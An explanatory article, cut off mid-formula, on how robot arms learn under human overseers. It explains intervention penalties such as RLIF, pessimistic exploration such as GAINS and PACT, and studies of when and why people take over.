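# Training robots to avoid actions a human overseer would interrupt: intervention penalties and pessimistic exploration

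## How a robot learns under a human overseer

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score better. A bad attempt in a simulator wastes some computing time, but on a real robot it can bend a connector, break a gripper or hurt somebody. Researchers therefore often put a person, called the overseer, beside the robot while it trains. The overseer intervenes when something looks wrong, by taking over the controls or halting the machine.

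An intervention gets the robot out of trouble once. Some methods also penalize the action just before each intervention, so that the robot learns to avoid actions a person would interrupt. A few of these also have the robot choose its actions during training based on the worse of their likely outcomes. Both ideas add to ordinary reinforcement learning and are hard to understand without knowing how it works.

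### Learning to insert a plug

Take a robot arm and a USB cable that lies loose on a table. The arm has to grasp the connector, push it into a slot on a computer motherboard and let go. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm on this task, and their settings serve as the example here. (The journal *Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.)

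Ten times a second, the arm's computer reads a state, which consists of images from two wrist cameras and one side camera, the gripper's position and speed, the forces on it, and how far open it is. The computer responds with an action, a small movement of the gripper (three directions, three rotations) plus a command to open, close or stay. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and here it is a neural network. The network outputs a bell curve over possible movements, and the arm executes a random draw from it. These draws let the robot explore, because it moves slightly differently each time it visits the same state, and occasionally one of these movements works better.

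An attempt lasts at most 120 steps, or 12 seconds. A classifier that has learned from example images to recognise a finished insertion pays a positive reward at success and zero otherwise, apart from a small deduction for needless gripper commands. What the robot should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

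The USB task used a discount factor γ of 0.98. If success gives a reward of 1, a success 50 steps away is worth about 0.36 now, and one 100 steps away is worth about 0.13. Faster insertion therefore has a higher value, even though the reward has no term for speed.

Almost every step pays zero, so the reward by itself gives little guidance about single movements. A second network, the critic, fills the gap. It estimates Q(s, a), the return that follows from action a in state s, and training pulls each estimate towards a target:

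$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from the current policy in that state. A slowly changing copy of the critic supplies the Q on the right, which keeps training stable. The push that seats the plug ends the attempt and has a target of 1. The movement before it had no reward but led to a state with a value of about 1, so its target is about 0.98, and the target for the movement before that is about 0.96. Over many updates, the value of the success spreads backwards to the approach and the grasp. A negative reward spreads backwards in the same way, and intervention penalties depend on this.

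The policy network, also called the actor, then shifts towards actions with high critic estimates. A bonus for variety stops the range of actions it samples from narrowing too early.

Each critic update needs only a state, an action, a reward and the next state, regardless of who or what chose the action. The system can therefore store every step in a replay buffer and reuse it many times. This approach, called off-policy learning, makes good use of scarce robot time and lets the system store a person's actions alongside the robot's own.

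### Why exploration is dangerous on hardware

The USB run took 50,000 steps, or about 83 minutes of movement at ten steps a second, within two and a half hours of training. The policy chose each of its movements partly at random. Luo and colleagues limited the damage with a low-level controller that makes the arm behave somewhat like a spring and restricts the targets it moves toward. Some movements can still do harm. In their memory-card task, slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and in their solid-state-drive task, a rough insertion can damage the contact pins. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, notes that a failure may also leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

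Even with gentler hardware, the critic's estimates depend on stored experience. Suppose the arm has never pressed down with the connector a few millimetres off the slot. The critic still outputs a value for that movement, because a neural network gives an output for any input. But that value is an extrapolation, and it may be too high because pressing down when the connector is aligned comes just before success. The buffer holds no evidence against the movement until the arm has tried it and failed, so an ordinary learner has to make the mistake, usually more than once, before it can learn to avoid it.

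Another problem is that the task reward is zero both when the robot bends pins and when it harmlessly runs out of time. A robot learning from this reward alone cannot learn to prefer the harmless failure.

A robot can test a movement in a learned model of the world before making it, but *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that someone then has to train the additional model. Model-free learners have no such predictor, and *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) concluded that a person ready to intervene was then the only way to prevent every catastrophe during their training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) says that constant human supervision limits how long and how widely robots can train, for reasons that include fatigue, slow reactions and cost.

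### One training episode

Luo and colleagues call their system HIL-SERL, short for Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning. It has become a standard baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with it on five real manipulation tasks, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) does the same on tasks that again include USB insertion.

Before training, a person steers the arm by hand to collect examples for the success classifier, typically 200 of success and 1,000 of anything else. The person also records 20 demonstrations of the whole task, which go into a demonstration buffer. A separate RL buffer fills as the robot practises.

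Under HIL-SERL's procedure, an episode might go like this (the timings are invented). A script returns the arm to its starting area, with a random shift of position and angle. The policy then controls the arm for five seconds. The arm grasps the connector at a tilt, carries it to the slot and starts to press it against the edge. The overseer takes over from the policy using a SpaceMouse, a kind of three-dimensional joystick, and spends two seconds lifting and straightening the connector. The overseer lets go and the policy resumes. Three seconds later, the connector is in the slot and the classifier gives the reward.

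That makes 100 recorded steps: 50 by the robot, 20 by the person and 30 by the robot again. All 100 go into the RL buffer, and the person's 20 also go into the demonstration buffer. Meanwhile, a learner process on the computer keeps updating the critic and the policy, and every so often sends the updated policy to the arm. The learner draws half of each training batch from each buffer. Since the demonstration buffer is much smaller, each of the person's steps is sampled far more often than each of the robot's.

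Step 50, the press that made the overseer reach for the mouse, has a reward of zero, the same as the 49 steps before it. HIL-SERL stores the correction but does not penalise the intervention. The rescue can even raise the estimated value of the steps that led to it, because the attempt ended in success and the value of that success spreads backwards. Luo and colleagues warn of a similar problem. If the overseer keeps making long interventions that end in success, the critic overestimates returns, particularly early on, and training can become unstable. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the overseer made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore.

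The corrections clearly helped. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, and nearly all of them took one to two and a half hours of training. When the researchers replaced the corrections with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on inserting a memory card and to zero on assembling a car dashboard with two arms. Flipping an object in a pan still reached 100%, so the need for corrections varies with the task. The share of steps under human control also fell towards zero during training, but this may overstate the robot's progress, because overseers in HIL-SERL deliberately intervene less as the policy improves.

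The paper provides less evidence about safety because its main measures were success, speed and the rate of intervention. It does report that the assembled computer booted, and cites this as a sign that training had not damaged the delicate parts.

### The correction and the fact of stepping in

When the overseer takes the mouse, the robot's computer receives two pieces of information. One is the correction itself, the lifting and straightening. The other is that a person thought it necessary to step in at that moment. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write this down as a pair of functions: g gives the probability that the person intervenes, given what has happened recently, and π_h gives what the person then does. The behaviour that reaches the motors is a mixture of the person's policy and the robot's:

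$$\pi'(a) = g\,\pi_h(a) + (1-g)\,\pi(a)$$

A method can learn from π_h, from g, or from both.

HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is an imitation learning method, in which the robot learns by copying a person and needs no reward. When a robot learns from demonstrations alone, a small error can take it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it errs again, and the errors compound. HG-DAgger lets the robot drive until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The system adds only the person's actions to the training data, along with the robot's sensor readings at the time, and retrains the policy to reproduce those actions. In a simulated driving task that required weaving between stationary cars, the robot learned faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than by copying demonstrations alone or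 with the earlier DAgger method, which switches control between person and machine at random.

Kelly and colleagues logged how much an ensemble of networks disagreed each time the person took over, and derived a threshold for risky situations from these records. They used the threshold to assess the finished policy, not to train it. They also state that safety during training depends on the person, so the method does not suit settings where people cannot spot danger and react in time.

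A robot that learns by copying a person's corrections inherits whatever is clumsy in them, which limits its performance. On the USB task, a policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 26% of trials, while one trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in 100%, with the same number of episodes and a comparable amount of intervention. HIL-SERL overcomes this limit by judging the person's actions by the task reward. Zhang and colleagues observe that it still makes no explicit use of the fact that the person stepped in.

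The fact that an overseer intervened can be more useful to the robot than the correction itself. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method that turns interventions into negative rewards, gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations. People often find it easier to see that something is going wrong than to correct it well. When an overseer yanks the arm away from the slot, the movement is a poor demonstration of plug insertion, but the robot can still learn from the interruption to avoid the push that came before it.

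The episode above would leave different traces in the three kinds of system:

| Steps | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | Learner with an intervention penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, before the takeover | Not used for imitation | Stored, reward zero | Stored, with a negative reward on the last step |
| Person | Imitated | Stored in both buffers | Stored as experience |
| Robot, after release | Not used for imitation | Stored, with a reward for success | Stored, with a reward for success if the method uses one |

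### Penalising, choosing cautiously and blocking

Suppose the connector is again slightly off the slot and the policy is about to press down.

With an intervention penalty, the arm presses, the overseer takes over, and the system gives the press a negative reward. The critic's estimates then drop for that movement and the ones that led up to it. The penalty only protects the connector in later attempts, so whether it gets damaged in this one depends on how quickly the overseer reacts.

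Pessimistic exploration acts earlier, while the computer is choosing a movement. The computer draws several candidate movements from the policy, compares the lower part of each one's estimated range of returns, and executes the candidate for which that part is highest, as Zhang and colleagues do in GAINS. This can protect the connector in the current attempt if the critic has already learned from earlier penalties that presses of this kind tend to end badly. In a region the robot has never visited, the critic is extrapolating the lower part of the range as much as the average.

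Blocking stops a command before it reaches the motors. A person can do this if the process is slow enough. Otherwise, a trained predictor can do it, like the one Saunders and colleagues trained to imitate a person's decisions to intervene. A correct block leaves the connector untouched, but the policy will keep outputting the same press command until something lowers the critic's estimate of that command's value.

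## Turning an intervention into a penalty

When a human takes over, the system can lower that estimate with a negative reward. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) learns from this negative reward alone. Luo and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, still lists it first among the methods that learn from interventions through rewards. Later systems have changed the size of the penalty, its placement and the other rewards the robot receives.

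### Labelling the step before the takeover

RLIF trains in rounds. In each round the robot makes several attempts while the overseer watches. If the overseer takes the controls at step t, the computer goes back one step and attaches the penalty to the robot's last action:

$$r_{t-1} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the overseer takes over at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The person may control the robot for a few steps and then hand back control, and may do this several times in one attempt. Every transition goes into the buffer, including those from the person's actions. An ordinary off-policy learner then trains on the whole buffer, and the next round starts with the updated policy. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an existing actor-critic learner, and changed only the reward labels. Success earns no reward, so the highest possible return is 0, which the robot gets if the overseer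 never steps in.

The penalties are therefore only as informative as the overseer's timing. RLIF doesn't need the person to drive well, but it does need them to step in more often when the robot's action is bad. For their simulations, Luo and colleagues wrote this down with two separate stand-ins for the person. A policy π_exp supplies the corrective actions, and a value function Q_ref judges how well the robot is doing. The simulated overseer intervenes with probability

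$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s, \pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The overseer usually steps in when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a tolerance δ. The probability that they follow this rule is β. With β at 0.95, a typical setting in the experiments, the overseer misses one bad action in twenty and interrupts one acceptable action in twenty. Real overseers also react late and inconsistently, which this model leaves out.

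### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

Suppose the arm from the USB example grasps the connector at a tilt, carries it to the slot and presses, and the overseer takes over. RLIF gives the press a reward of −1. If the critic expects no further interventions, its target for the press is also −1. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, and a policy that always goes on to press, the movement just before the press is worth −0.99, a movement ten steps before it about −0.90, and the tilted grasp, thirty steps before it, about −0.74. A straight grasp that leads to an uninterrupted insertion stays at 0. The policy therefore shifts towards straight grasps, even though nobody marked the tilted grasp as a mistake.

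The penalty stops spreading to earlier steps at any state where the robot can still avoid an intervention. If the policy learns to straighten the connector before pressing, and the overseer allows it, the value of the state before the press returns to 0, and so do the values of earlier steps. The value stays low for any action that leads to a state where the overseer will intervene no matter what the robot does next.

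This is how RLIF can handle the safety driver who brakes just before a collision. If the driver would have stepped in at that distance whatever the car did, every action there has a value of about −1, and the low value spreads back to the decision to approach at speed. A car that slows down earlier keeps a value of 0. But if the driver would have let the car brake for itself at the last moment, late braking brings no penalty, and RLIF gives the car no incentive to slow down sooner.

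Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism on a six-by-six grid, where a computer can calculate values exactly. The task reward, which was hidden from the learner, favoured one route from corner to corner. Within 20 rounds of five attempts each, high values lay along that route and the learned policy followed it, although the learner had received only intervention penalties.

### What the theoretical guarantee requires

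Luo and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short. Let V^π be the return that a policy π would earn under the true task reward, which the robot never receives, and let V* be the best possible return. If π̃ is a policy that does as well as possible on the intervention reward, then

$$V^* - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

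The first term is the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the policy behind the overseer's judgement and that of the policy behind the overseer's driving. Bad driving therefore doesn't worsen the bound if the overseer judges well. The same argument applied to DAgger gives a bound that contains only the driving policy's shortfall. The second term grows with the tolerance δ and with ε, which measures how often the learned policy's action differs from those of the overseer's two policies.

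The proof assumes that the overseer follows the intervention rule above with β greater than one half, and that neither the overseer's own driving nor the reference policy would trigger an intervention by the overseer's standard. It also assumes that the learner finds the true optimum of the intervention reward, which no one can confirm for a neural network controlling a real robot arm.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be loose. Any difference between two actions counts fully toward ε, and two continuous movements almost never match exactly, so ε would be close to 1 on a robot arm. With task rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the overseer tolerates a shortfall of 1, the second term is also about 100, so the bound doesn't rule anything out.

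Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But they compare two upper bounds, which doesn't settle which method does better on a given task, although they construct a two-action example in which both bounds are exact. The theorem also applies only to the finished policy, so it doesn't limit how many accidents happen during training.

### The original experiments

The 2023 experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they compared RLIF with imitation methods, not with today's baselines. They do show where RLIF's strength came from. In simulation, Luo and colleagues deliberately used weak experts to supply the corrections. In the scores below, 100 matches a strong reference expert.

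| Task and skill of the correcting expert | RLIF, value-based timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |

On the walker, the imitation methods performed about as well as a poor expert, while RLIF performed far better. When the interventions were timed at random, RLIF lost nearly all of this advantage.

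A further test on the walker varied the quality of the value function used to decide when to intervene. With the weakest expert supplying the corrections, RLIF scored 103 when that function came from data at about the 110 level, 67 when it came from data at the 60 level, and 34 at the 10 level. The first score matches the main result, so the overseer in the table gave poor corrections but had excellent judgement about when to intervene. RLIF still needed knowledge of the task, which it got from the timing of the interventions. The simulations can't show how often real people combine good judgement with poor control of the robot.

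Luo and colleagues therefore also tried a human overseer with a real seven-jointed arm. They started the buffer with five deliberately imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computation, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. These results are good for a robot trained without a task reward, but 20 trials is a small test. A policy that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all 20 about 12% of the time.

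### How large the penalty has to be

Avoiding interventions is not the same as doing the task, and a penalty alone can stop working once the robot has learned to avoid them. When Zhang and colleagues trained RLIF to open a simulated cabinet, the original version kept pace with one that also received success rewards for about 3,000 steps and then deteriorated quickly. Their own system, GAINS, uses a mixed reward: +10 for success and −1 for the step just before an intervention. (A safety violation also costs 1, and on real robots every other step costs 0.05.)

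Once success pays, the penalty has to compete with it. The discount factor, 0.97 in GAINS, determines the outcome by favouring quick success. Suppose the robot can take a careful route that succeeds in 15 steps without an intervention, or a hasty one that triggers an intervention now and succeeds 10 steps later. Leaving out the small cost per step, the two are worth

$$\text{careful: } 10 \times 0.97^{15} \approx 6.33 \qquad\qquad \text{hasty: } -1 + 10 \times 0.97^{10} \approx -1 + 7.37 = 6.37$$

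With a penalty of 1, the hasty route is still worth slightly more than the careful one, so the robot's choice doesn't change. A penalty of 2 lowers the hasty route's value to 5.37, and the robot does better to take the careful route. The break-even penalty is about 1.04. Subtracting 0.05 per step raises it, because the careful route has more steps. With a penalty of 1, the careful route is then worth about 5.72 and the hasty route about 5.99, so the penalty has to exceed roughly 1.27 to change the robot's choice.

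In general, a penalty c protects a careful route of n steps against a hasty one that succeeds after k steps only if

$$c > 10\,(0.97^{k} - 0.97^{n})$$

The same penalty therefore buys different amounts of patience at different distances from the goal:

| Steps from the takeover to success on the hasty route | Extra steps the careful route can take, penalty 1 | Extra steps, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|
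| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 30 | 9 | 22 |

A fixed penalty is weakest when the robot is close to success. When the task is inserting a plug, this is when the connector meets the slot and a rough movement can do the most damage.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives the same reward of +10 and subtracts 0.05 for every other step, with no extra penalty for a takeover. Under that reward, the hasty route scores much higher.

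A very large penalty causes the opposite problem. Suppose that pressing the plug home succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to an intervention that ends the attempt. Ignoring discounting, the expected return from pressing is 5 − c/2. If c is above 10, this is negative, and the robot does better by hovering over the slot and never trying.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by keeping the penalty tiny. The robot starts from a frozen policy trained on 20 demonstrations and learns small corrections to add to its actions. It receives a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure. When a human takes over, the penalty is 0.05 for the last step before the takeover, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last, because earlier actions are less certain to have led to it. Only the first two interventions in an attempt are penalized,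 which keeps the penalties from outweighing the success reward.

On an easy peg-insertion task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes, while the version without this reward shaping had reached only 92% when training stopped at 30 minutes and still needed regular interventions. By the arithmetic above, such a penalty should hardly matter. With a discount factor of 0.97, which Res-HIL also uses, one step of delay reduces the remaining value by 3%, or about 0.22 when success is ten steps away.

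The penalty may help most before the robot has two successful routes to choose between. Early in training, the value of success has not yet spread back to most states, so the critic's estimates for many actions are about equal and even a penalty of 0.05 can separate them. The test covered one easy task, and if the researchers removed the penalty for failed attempts along with the rest of the shaping, that may account for part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that a penalty can speed up learning even when it is too small to settle the choice in the example.

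### Who is driving after the takeover

The value of 7.37 for the hasty route depends on who completes it. In the recorded attempt, the overseer completed part of it. The critic's target is −1 + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the state in which the overseer took over and a′ is drawn from the robot's policy, not the overseer's action. This off-policy critic therefore estimates what would follow if the policy carried on alone. A critic trained on the recorded return of the whole attempt would instead estimate the route's value as if the overseer rescued the robot every time.

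Early in training, the policy can't straighten a tilted connector, so the correct value of carrying on alone is close to zero. The press is then worth about −1, compared with 6.33 for the careful route, and even a small penalty is more than enough to deter it. Later, the policy learns the rescue from the person's recorded steps. Carrying on alone becomes worth up to 7.60, or 7.37 after one step of discounting, and the value of the press rises towards the 6.37 in the example. The penalty therefore deters the robot least once it has learned to repair the damage, and a penalty of 1 no longer prevents the press even if the overseer still objects to it.

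The data also lacks the robot's own next action in state s′, because the person had the controls and the buffer recorded the person's action instead. The critic has to extrapolate what the robot's action would have led to, and it has been trained on a success that followed from the same state.

### Why a rescued success should not reward the mistake

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effect of this on five real tasks. They trained HIL-SERL and, in attempts that succeeded after a takeover, used a separate model trained on demonstrations to estimate task progress and identify the stretches where it was falling. On those stretches, the critic overestimated the robot's actual return by between 0.02 and 0.11 on average.

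The comparison understates the problem because the recorded return includes success achieved with the person's help. That return is probably higher than what the policy could have earned alone, and the critic's estimates were higher still. The policy can therefore learn to repeat the mistakes that made the intervention necessary.

PACT adjusts the penalty to the size of the critic's error. At the moment of takeover, it compares the critic's estimate for the person's action with its estimate for an action drawn from the policy. If the policy's action scores higher, contrary to the overseer's judgment, PACT subtracts the difference from the targets for the faulty stretch. It applies the full deduction to the last step of the stretch and only about 5% of it to the first. Average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to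 32%.

PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the person's actions, so the corrected values can't account for the whole gain. But on the insertion task, removing the value correction cut success after 30 minutes from 90% to 60%, while removing the direct pull cut it only to 80%. A weakness of the formula is that the deduction is zero whenever the critic already ranks the person's action higher, even if both estimates are far too high.

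*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by withholding the credit. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large network pretrained to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method trains a critic to estimate the probability that the current policy will succeed from a given state, then trains the policy to imitate the robot's own successful steps, giving more weight to those that raise this probability. A second estimate, of the number of steps left, favours faster progress once success is likely.

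The critic learns the probability from steps labelled by whether the attempt succeeded or failed. If the robot worked alone, every step gets the label. If the overseer intervened, only the robot's steps after the last takeover get it. In the earlier USB episode, where the robot took 50 steps, the person took 20 and the robot took another 30, only the last 30 would be labelled as a success. The first 50 would get no label, and the person's 20 would serve as demonstrations. If the person finishes the job, none of the robot's steps are labelled as a success. The rule also keeps good corrections from being labelled as failures when the robot fails after resuming.

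This approach discards some useful information. Most of the 50 steps before the takeover may have been good, but they lose their credit along with the bad press. The press also goes unpunished, whereas an intervention penalty would push the policy away from it.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on three two-armed tasks with soft objects, such as putting a marker into a pencil pouch and zipping it up. Ordinary training on demonstrations gave success rates of 36%, 44% and 12%. The best versions of the method, after extra rounds of practice, reached 92%, 88% and 38%. With the same amount of practice as the competing methods, it reached 60%, 78% and 22%, still the highest on each task. None of the comparisons changed only the credit rule, so it is unknown how much that rule contributed. But in one pencil-pouch attempt, the estimated probability of success fell sharply after a missed grasp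 and recovered while the person restored the grip, as it should if the rescue had not inflated the value of the mistake.

Any such rule depends on marking where the robot's mistake ends and the rescue begins, and Fang and colleagues warn that wrongly recorded boundaries would corrupt the critic's labels. The right boundary may not be the moment the person takes the controls. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, separates the first part of a takeover, when the person is still adapting to the robot's position, from the recovery that follows. By default it places the penalty after the adaptation. In a whiteboard-wiping task, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65% to 50% with other settings equal, because the person's initial adjustments then counted as part of the recovery. *ROVE* argues that it is safer to place the boundary slightly late than slightly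 early, since a late boundary may only leave out some early recovery actions.

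## When and why people intervene

RLIF, GAINS and Res-HIL place their penalties by counting back from the moment the overseer takes the controls. ROVE starts from the same moment but shifts the penalty slightly. This makes sense if people intervene promptly and in response to what the robot has just done. Researchers have since tested both assumptions with real people and found that the takeover is only a rough guide to when the robot made its mistake.

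### How much the timing varies

For GAINS, Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently people choose when to intervene. They collected 100 videos of π0, a pretrained VLA, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by more than 10 frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames per second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of the marks differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

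An arm that acts ten times a second takes about three steps in a third of a second and 33 steps in 3.3 seconds. The critic can attribute part of a late penalty to the earlier mistake. With a discount factor of 0.97, a penalty of 1 that comes 33 steps late lowers the value of the mistake by about 0.37 if an intervention always follows. If the robot recovers by itself half the time before the overseer reacts, the value falls by only about 0.18.

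The full penalty applies to whatever the robot was doing when the overseer reacted, even if the mistake came earlier. Suppose the arm grasps the USB connector at a tilt, and the overseer notices only while the arm is correctly carrying it towards the slot. The carrying movement gets the −1. The camera images look much the same when the connector is straight, so the critic may lower its estimate for good carrying movements too.

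The operators were watching recordings, not supervising a live robot, so they had no controls and nothing to protect, and after the first viewing they knew how each attempt would end. Knowing the ending should have made their marks more consistent, so a live overseer, who sees each attempt only once, may well be less consistent. But a person who could prevent real damage might also pay closer attention. The videos showed only failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often an operator would interrupt an attempt that was about to succeed.

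RLIF did badly when Zhang and colleagues used it to train a real robot arm to insert a USB plug, possibly because of poorly timed interventions. They suspect that the overseer intervened late or inaccurately because something blocked the view and the task needed great precision, but they did not measure this. Their own method allows for such variation by estimating the whole range of returns that can follow an action.

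### Intervening when progress stalls

Even an overseer who intervenes promptly may not be reacting to the robot's last action. Teegavarapu and colleagues studied this with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. They watched the arm from two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, with a person in control for about 40,000 of them.

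Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the robot's behavior before each takeover. They first tested the rule that Luo and colleagues had used for RLIF's simulated overseers, in which a person steps in when the robot's action is clearly worse than an available alternative. The data did not fit this rule, because the gap in value between the robot's action and the best action was about the same in states where people intervened as in states where they didn't.

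Recent progress separated the two kinds of state much better. Let V\*(s) be the return that the reference policy would earn from state s. Progress over the last k steps is then

$$\Delta_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

People tended to take over after V\* had levelled off or fallen, and this held for every participant and every task. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) similarly reports that people tend to intervene when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task and hand back control once it is through.

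When success is the only reward, V\* rises as the robot gets closer to success. With a discount factor of 0.98, an arm that is 60 steps from success has a value of about 0.30. If it works well for 20 steps, the value rises to 0.45. If it fumbles for those 20 steps and gets only 2 steps closer, the value rises to just 0.31, even if no single movement is bad in itself.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a model of the overseer:

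$$P(\text{intervene}) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \Delta_t < \delta\\ \beta & \text{if } \Delta_t \ge \delta\end{cases}$$

Here δ is the least progress the overseer accepts. The overseer intervenes with probability α when progress is below δ and with probability β when it is above. The researchers chose one k and one δ for all participants and tasks by searching for the pair that best predicted when people had intervened.

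Ten steps of perfect work add less value far from the goal than close to it, which causes a problem if δ is fixed above zero. With γ at 0.98, ten perfect steps that leave the robot 20 steps from success add about 0.12, but ten that leave it 120 steps away add only 0.016. If δ were 0.05, the model would treat any robot still more than about 64 steps from success as stalled, however well it was working. A person who could see the arm moving steadily towards the connector would not make this error.

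The finding also changes what a robot learns from an intervention penalty. Suppose the USB arm hovers beside the slot for three seconds, making small, harmless movements, until the overseer loses patience and takes over. The −1 falls on the last of 30 similar movements. If hovering regularly ends in a takeover, the critic learns to assign a low value to the whole hover, and the robot learns to proceed sooner. This is useful, but the robot has learned to avoid slowness rather than danger. A robot that slows down to protect the contact pins could receive the same penalty.

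The study's design may have made stalls look like a more important reason for intervening than they are elsewhere. Teegavarapu and colleagues report that participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow in making progress. If participants were told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions. The arm was also simulated, so it couldn't break anything or hurt anyone. People watching a real arm press on a motherboard may intervene because of danger much more often.

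### The corrections were often no better

RLIF's rule also implies that a person who steps in usually has a better action than the robot's. In the same data, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps the task would still take after a given action by the number it would take after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for people's interventions and 1.91 for their full demonstrations. About 30% of the intervention segments left the robot further from success than it was when the person took over.

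People may be worse at taking over halfway through a task than at doing it from the start, because they have to start from an awkward position and work out what the robot was attempting. Judging them by the reference policy can also be misleading. Most of these tasks have several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, and a person who switches to another solution can seem to undo progress at first.

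Poor corrections affect RLIF less because it relies on the overseer's judgement about when to intervene. But in this study, people usually took over after the robot had made no progress for a while, so a takeover doesn't identify the movement that caused the problem.

### How well the model predicts an intervention

A system that could predict interventions might block an action before a person had to. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested three models on human data they had held back: their progress model, a model based on single actions, and one that intervened at random at the human rate. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that were real, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted. The last three columns are calculated from these scores, given that a random model's precision equals the share of steps that count as interventions, here about 84 in 1,000.

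| Model | Precision | Recall | Predicted per 1,000 steps | Correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| Poor single action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 | 46 |
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 | 33 |

The progress model is clearly the best of the three, with about twice the precision of chance, but it would still be poor at deciding which actions to block. A system that stopped the robot whenever the model predicted an intervention would stop it on 29% of steps. More than four in five of those stops would be unnecessary, and the robot would still carry out about 40% of the actions that a person would have interrupted.

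Some of this error comes from the scoring method, which counts a takeover predicted half a second early as both a false alarm and a miss. Operators in the GAINS study varied so much on identical videos that no model could match an overseer step by step. A predictor that only had to identify the right two or three seconds would score better. But the progress model had access to the value function of a policy that had already mastered the task, an advantage that a robot in training lacks.

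Teegavarapu and colleagues mainly wanted the model to stand in for people when researchers compare learning methods, and it did this well. Six methods tested on two simulated tasks ranked in the same order under the progress model as under four human supervisors. If all orders were equally likely, the chance of a match would be 1 in 720. Simulated overseers who reacted to single actions favoured HG-DAgger, while those who intervened at random favoured HIL-SERL. RLIF's walker and hopper scores came from an overseer who judged single actions, so they may not hold for people who wait until progress stalls before intervening.

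### Expectations and the effort of stepping in

A person has to decide whether to take over without having seen the robot's next action. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the decision this way. In its example, a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. Whether somebody intervenes depends on what they expect the robot to do and how bad the result would be. If the jar were plastic, they would be more likely to let the robot carry on.

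Let a be the action the person would take and π̂ the person's mental model of the robot, meaning what they expect it to do. The probability of an intervention is

$$P(\text{intervene} \mid a, s) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

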